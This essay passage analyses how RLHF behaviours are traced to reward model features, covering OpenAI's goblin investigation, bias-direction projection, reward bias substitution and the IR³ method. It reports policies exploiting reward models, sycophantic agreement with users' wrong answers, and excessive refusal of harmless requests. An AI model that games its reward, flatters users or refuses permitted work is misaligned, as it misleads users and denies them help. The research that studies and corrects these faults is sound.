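The second result refutes the claim that the feature was necessary. It doesn't prove that the feature had no effect in the original run, because other parts of the reward may also favour lists. Liu and colleagues found that a policy learned a length limit almost as well with the length reward's weight halved, so comparing the policies early in training is also worthwhile. Adding the feature to a reward that lacks it would test whether the feature is sufficient.

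Each reward needs several seeds because training runs differ by chance. If the share of lists has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, then with four seeds per reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.5 points. A fall of 26 points would be clear, but a fall of 5 could easily be noise.

### Making matched responses

Matching is easy for mathematics because a test can change only the final answer of a solution. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes such a test, in which replacing a wrong answer with the correct one raised the score from the paper's own reward model by 0.77 on average.

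A language model that rewrites a response to change its length or tone also changes other things. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. Suppose a long answer with clumsy grammar scores 5.0. The rewriter shortens it and tidies the grammar, and the result scores 4.9, so length seems to add only 0.1. The rewriter then lengthens the short version, and the score rises to 5.8. Both rewrites have tidy grammar, so the difference between their scores, 0.9, is a better estimate of the effect of length. The correction works to the extent that the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both rewrites.

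A researcher can also compare responses that the policy wrote itself, some with the behaviour and some without. If a behaviour $B$ appears in a share $p$ of the responses to a prompt, its covariance with the reward is

$$\text{Cov}(B, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid B] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{not } B]\big)$$

This is how fast the behaviour would spread if training changed each response's probability in proportion to its probability and its advantage. The comparison shows whether the reward favours responses with the behaviour, which is what affects the policy. It doesn't show which property the reward model detects, because the responses may differ in other ways too.

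### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that relied on this kind of comparison. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The first clue came from usage data. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without that personality. These figures linked the mentions to the personality but did not show that a reward caused them, because the prompt itself asked for playful language.

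OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The post doesn't give the size of the score differences or the number of datasets.

A matched comparison identified the reward, and OpenAI published no gradient tracing. The comparison does not show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or the playful writing around them. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the text would help distinguish the two. Either way, training could have spread the habit, because creature words appeared in the higher-scoring outputs.

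The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the use of creature words during training rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the prompt, and suggested that later training could reinforce it. Outputs with creature words had gone into the supervised fine-tuning data, which would make the next model more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further work identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. The similar rise without the prompt fits this explanation, but a second reward or dataset that favoured creature words everywhere could produce the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would test whether that reward caused the rise.

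OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Making the last two changes together leaves their separate effects unknown. Separating them would take four training runs:

| | Data unfiltered | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | Original training | Shows the effect of the data |
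| **Nerdy reward removed** | Shows the effect of the reward | OpenAI's remedy |

GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on that personality's prompt. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning creatures to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The post gives no mention rates for a model trained after both remedies. The investigation did measure a link between the habit and one specific reward, whereas OpenAI published no such link for the GPT-4o update.

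### Removing a bias by projecting out one direction

The Nerdy reward was a separate signal that OpenAI could switch off. A bias inside a reward model is harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tried to do so by deleting a single direction from the model's final internal state. They computed a concept direction $p$, scaled to length 1, from pairs such as long and short correct answers. They then subtracted the part of each internal state $h$ that lies along $p$:

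$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing remains along that direction. If a linear head computes the score, then

$$w\cdot h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

so the projection is equivalent to editing the reward direction $w$. This is the kind of edit that Nadaf proposed, though without the policy training.

The researchers tested five reward models: four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small text-reading network.

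| Bias | Size before the edit | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long answers, while several newer models favoured short ones even when they were wrong | Significantly smaller |
| Dislike of uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a hedge | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option | Significantly smaller in three models |
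| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 24% to 63% of cases in which the model otherwise knew the right answer | No reduction without other losses, such as less agreement with correct users |
| Style of particular language models | Correlations with the score of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Classed as resistant to a linear edit |

In DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067, even though the direction came only from answers to school mathematics problems. Sycophancy may have resisted the intervention because the reward model uses the same direction to detect agreement with the user, whether the user is correct or mistaken.

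Even for the biases that responded to the intervention, the direction could contain useful information. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the level of confidence a reward model preferred in an answer and whether the model had identified the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 in one model but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in another. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.353.

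Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, the position edit or all the edits combined, and stayed at 70.1% after the uncertainty edit. The paper counts an edit as harmless if it lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. This margin is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard are about 5 points apart.

### When removing one bias increases another

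In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that an edit can reduce the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score, with four random seeds for each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
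| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and neither did a measure of sycophancy. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

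The experiment doesn't establish Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. Short answers leave less room for hedges, so confidence might rise even if it had no effect on the reward model's score. Training with the length penalty alone, without the reward model's score, would show how much of the change comes from shortening. The penalty may also have added a bias instead of removing one. In tests by Fein and colleagues, this reward model already tended to score short wrong answers above long correct ones in mathematics.

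#### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the difference

Reward model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but training changes the responses a policy produces, and how they change depends on the policy that training started from. The proof by Lamparth and colleagues builds on this difference.

With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose each response has three numerical features: length, confidence and quality. Under the reference policy, they follow a normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $c$, the average features after training are

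$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Let the reward model give length a weight of $a$, although people care only about quality. Removing the length term lowers the average length by $a/\beta$. It also changes the average confidence by $-\rho\, a/\beta$ and the average quality by $-\tau\, a/\beta$. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference policy's responses, and $\tau$ is the correlation between length and quality. With $a$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

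| $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | The edit works |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
| −0.3 | 0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Confidence replaces length, and quality falls |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | The edit removes something useful |

The reward model, the edit and the test set are the same in all four cases, so every statistic computed from the test set is also the same, including accuracy and any statistic that uses the true quality of each response. These statistics therefore cannot be used to tell whether the edit led to a cure or a substitution.

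In this example, the reward model's weight for confidence never changes. In the second and third cases, confidence would rise by the same amount even if that weight were zero. It rises because this policy's short answers also tend to be confident, which "redirected pressure" describes only loosely. The products $g_j \cdot g_k$ in the earlier analysis of reward parts describe the same effect, in which pressure on one property changes the average of another.

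The result also depends on the test set being independent of the policy. A developer who samples responses from the reference policy can measure $\rho$ and $\tau$ and see the risk in advance. Accuracy would still be a poor measure, because it ignores the size of the score differences.

A second theorem shows that comparing the best policies for the original and edited rewards is enough. The developer needs to know the change in true quality and the change in every other feature that shouldn't matter. This result follows almost directly from how the paper defines the four outcomes. The practical difficulty is listing these features, because an unmeasured behaviour can still replace the one removed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more reference policies with different origins.

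In a review of 30 published methods for reducing reward biases, no paper reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution. For five methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, the papers reported better policy responses but didn't track the other features needed to rule out a substitution.

### What cheaper tests can replace

Rescoring responses with an edited reward model takes much less compute than training a policy, and it can refute an attribution early. If the policy's own responses with lists score no higher than those without, the reward isn't directly pushing the policy towards lists on those prompts. But rescoring can't show how much training would change the behaviour or what would replace it.

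*Best-of-n selection* is closer to training. The researcher samples $n$ responses to each prompt from the starting policy, then picks the highest-scoring one under the original reward and under the edited reward. Comparing the two sets of picks shows how the edit changes the targeted behaviour, its likely substitutes and the quality of the answers.

This test exposed a fault in an earlier correction for length bias, which adjusts scores using the relationship between score and length across all prompts. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, four of the models now favoured short answers, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, all five favoured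 long answers, and one model's best-of-n accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points. The pooled correlation includes differences between prompts, which don't affect which response to a given prompt wins.

The projection method did better. When Fein and colleagues chose among 64 responses per prompt, the average within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval prompts. A length-controlled measure of answer quality improved for four of the five models. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

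Best-of-n selection can only choose from responses the starting policy writes. A behaviour that appears in one response in a thousand would be present in only about 6% of groups of 64, but reinforcement learning could make it common over many updates. Selection also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it can't show a behaviour spreading from one kind of prompt to another. For example, it would have missed the rise in goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward didn't apply. It also can't show what happens when a developer trains the next model on the policy's outputs. Observing these effects requires a real training run.

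### Studies that edit a reward and retrain

Several studies do part of the full test. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) finds sparse autoencoder features associated with reward hacking and removes their influence on a reward model's scores for reasoning steps. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also edits a reward model through such features, but leaves using them during policy training to future work. Shinoda and colleagues trained policies after editing neurons, but only with DPO.

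In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) test an attribution to preference data by retraining the reward model. For each training pair, they estimate how giving it more weight would change the model's loss on parts of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. To estimate this, they slightly vary the trained model's parameters and measure how the losses on the pair and the benchmark vary together. They then calculate new weights for all the pairs and retrain.

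The table shows the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model, averaged over five seeds.

| Test pairs | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Wrong answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The gain in the last row nearly equals the loss in the first, and accuracy on pairs with matching styles barely changed. The reward model relies less on style but isn't better at recognising correct answers. Wang and colleagues calculated the weights to produce this trade-off.

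As a side effect, the reweighting made accuracy collapse on safety prompts that the model should answer instead of refusing. The new weights indicated that a small class of training pairs was the main cause, and ablating those pairs confirmed it. The ablation successfully tested an attribution of the reward model's behaviour, but not of a policy's.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, come closest to the full test, because they edit a reward and then train a policy on it with PPO. Their method starts from a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model:

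1. Train a new reward network to distinguish the exploiting policy's responses from those of the model before RLHF.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's final internal state.
3. Collect roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploiting behaviour. Select features that raise the score on these examples and whose average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal.
4. Remove those features from the reward, or subtract a multiple of their contribution as a penalty, and continue training the policy.

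The method selected 19 features for excessive caution. GPT-4o described them as refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. The first results column in the table comes from an experiment with a known true reward, and the others from the experiment on caution.

| Training | Overestimate of the true reward | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
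| Best earlier method tested (InfoRM) | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Selected features removed | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Selected features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The policy refused fewer harmless requests and slightly more harmful ones, so the edit didn't just make it less cautious about everything. Beigi and colleagues also report that its general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. The method worked well as a repair in these experiments.

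The experiment is weaker as a test of what caused the refusals. The features belong to a reward that the researchers reconstructed from the policy's responses. Many different rewards can produce the same policy, so the original reward model may have favoured refusals through different parts. The penalty version is especially hard to interpret, because penalising any feature that detects refusals would reduce them, whatever caused them. Removing the features is a fairer test, but training continued from the exploiting policy instead of the original starting model, and the main comparison has no run in which the researchers removed random features.
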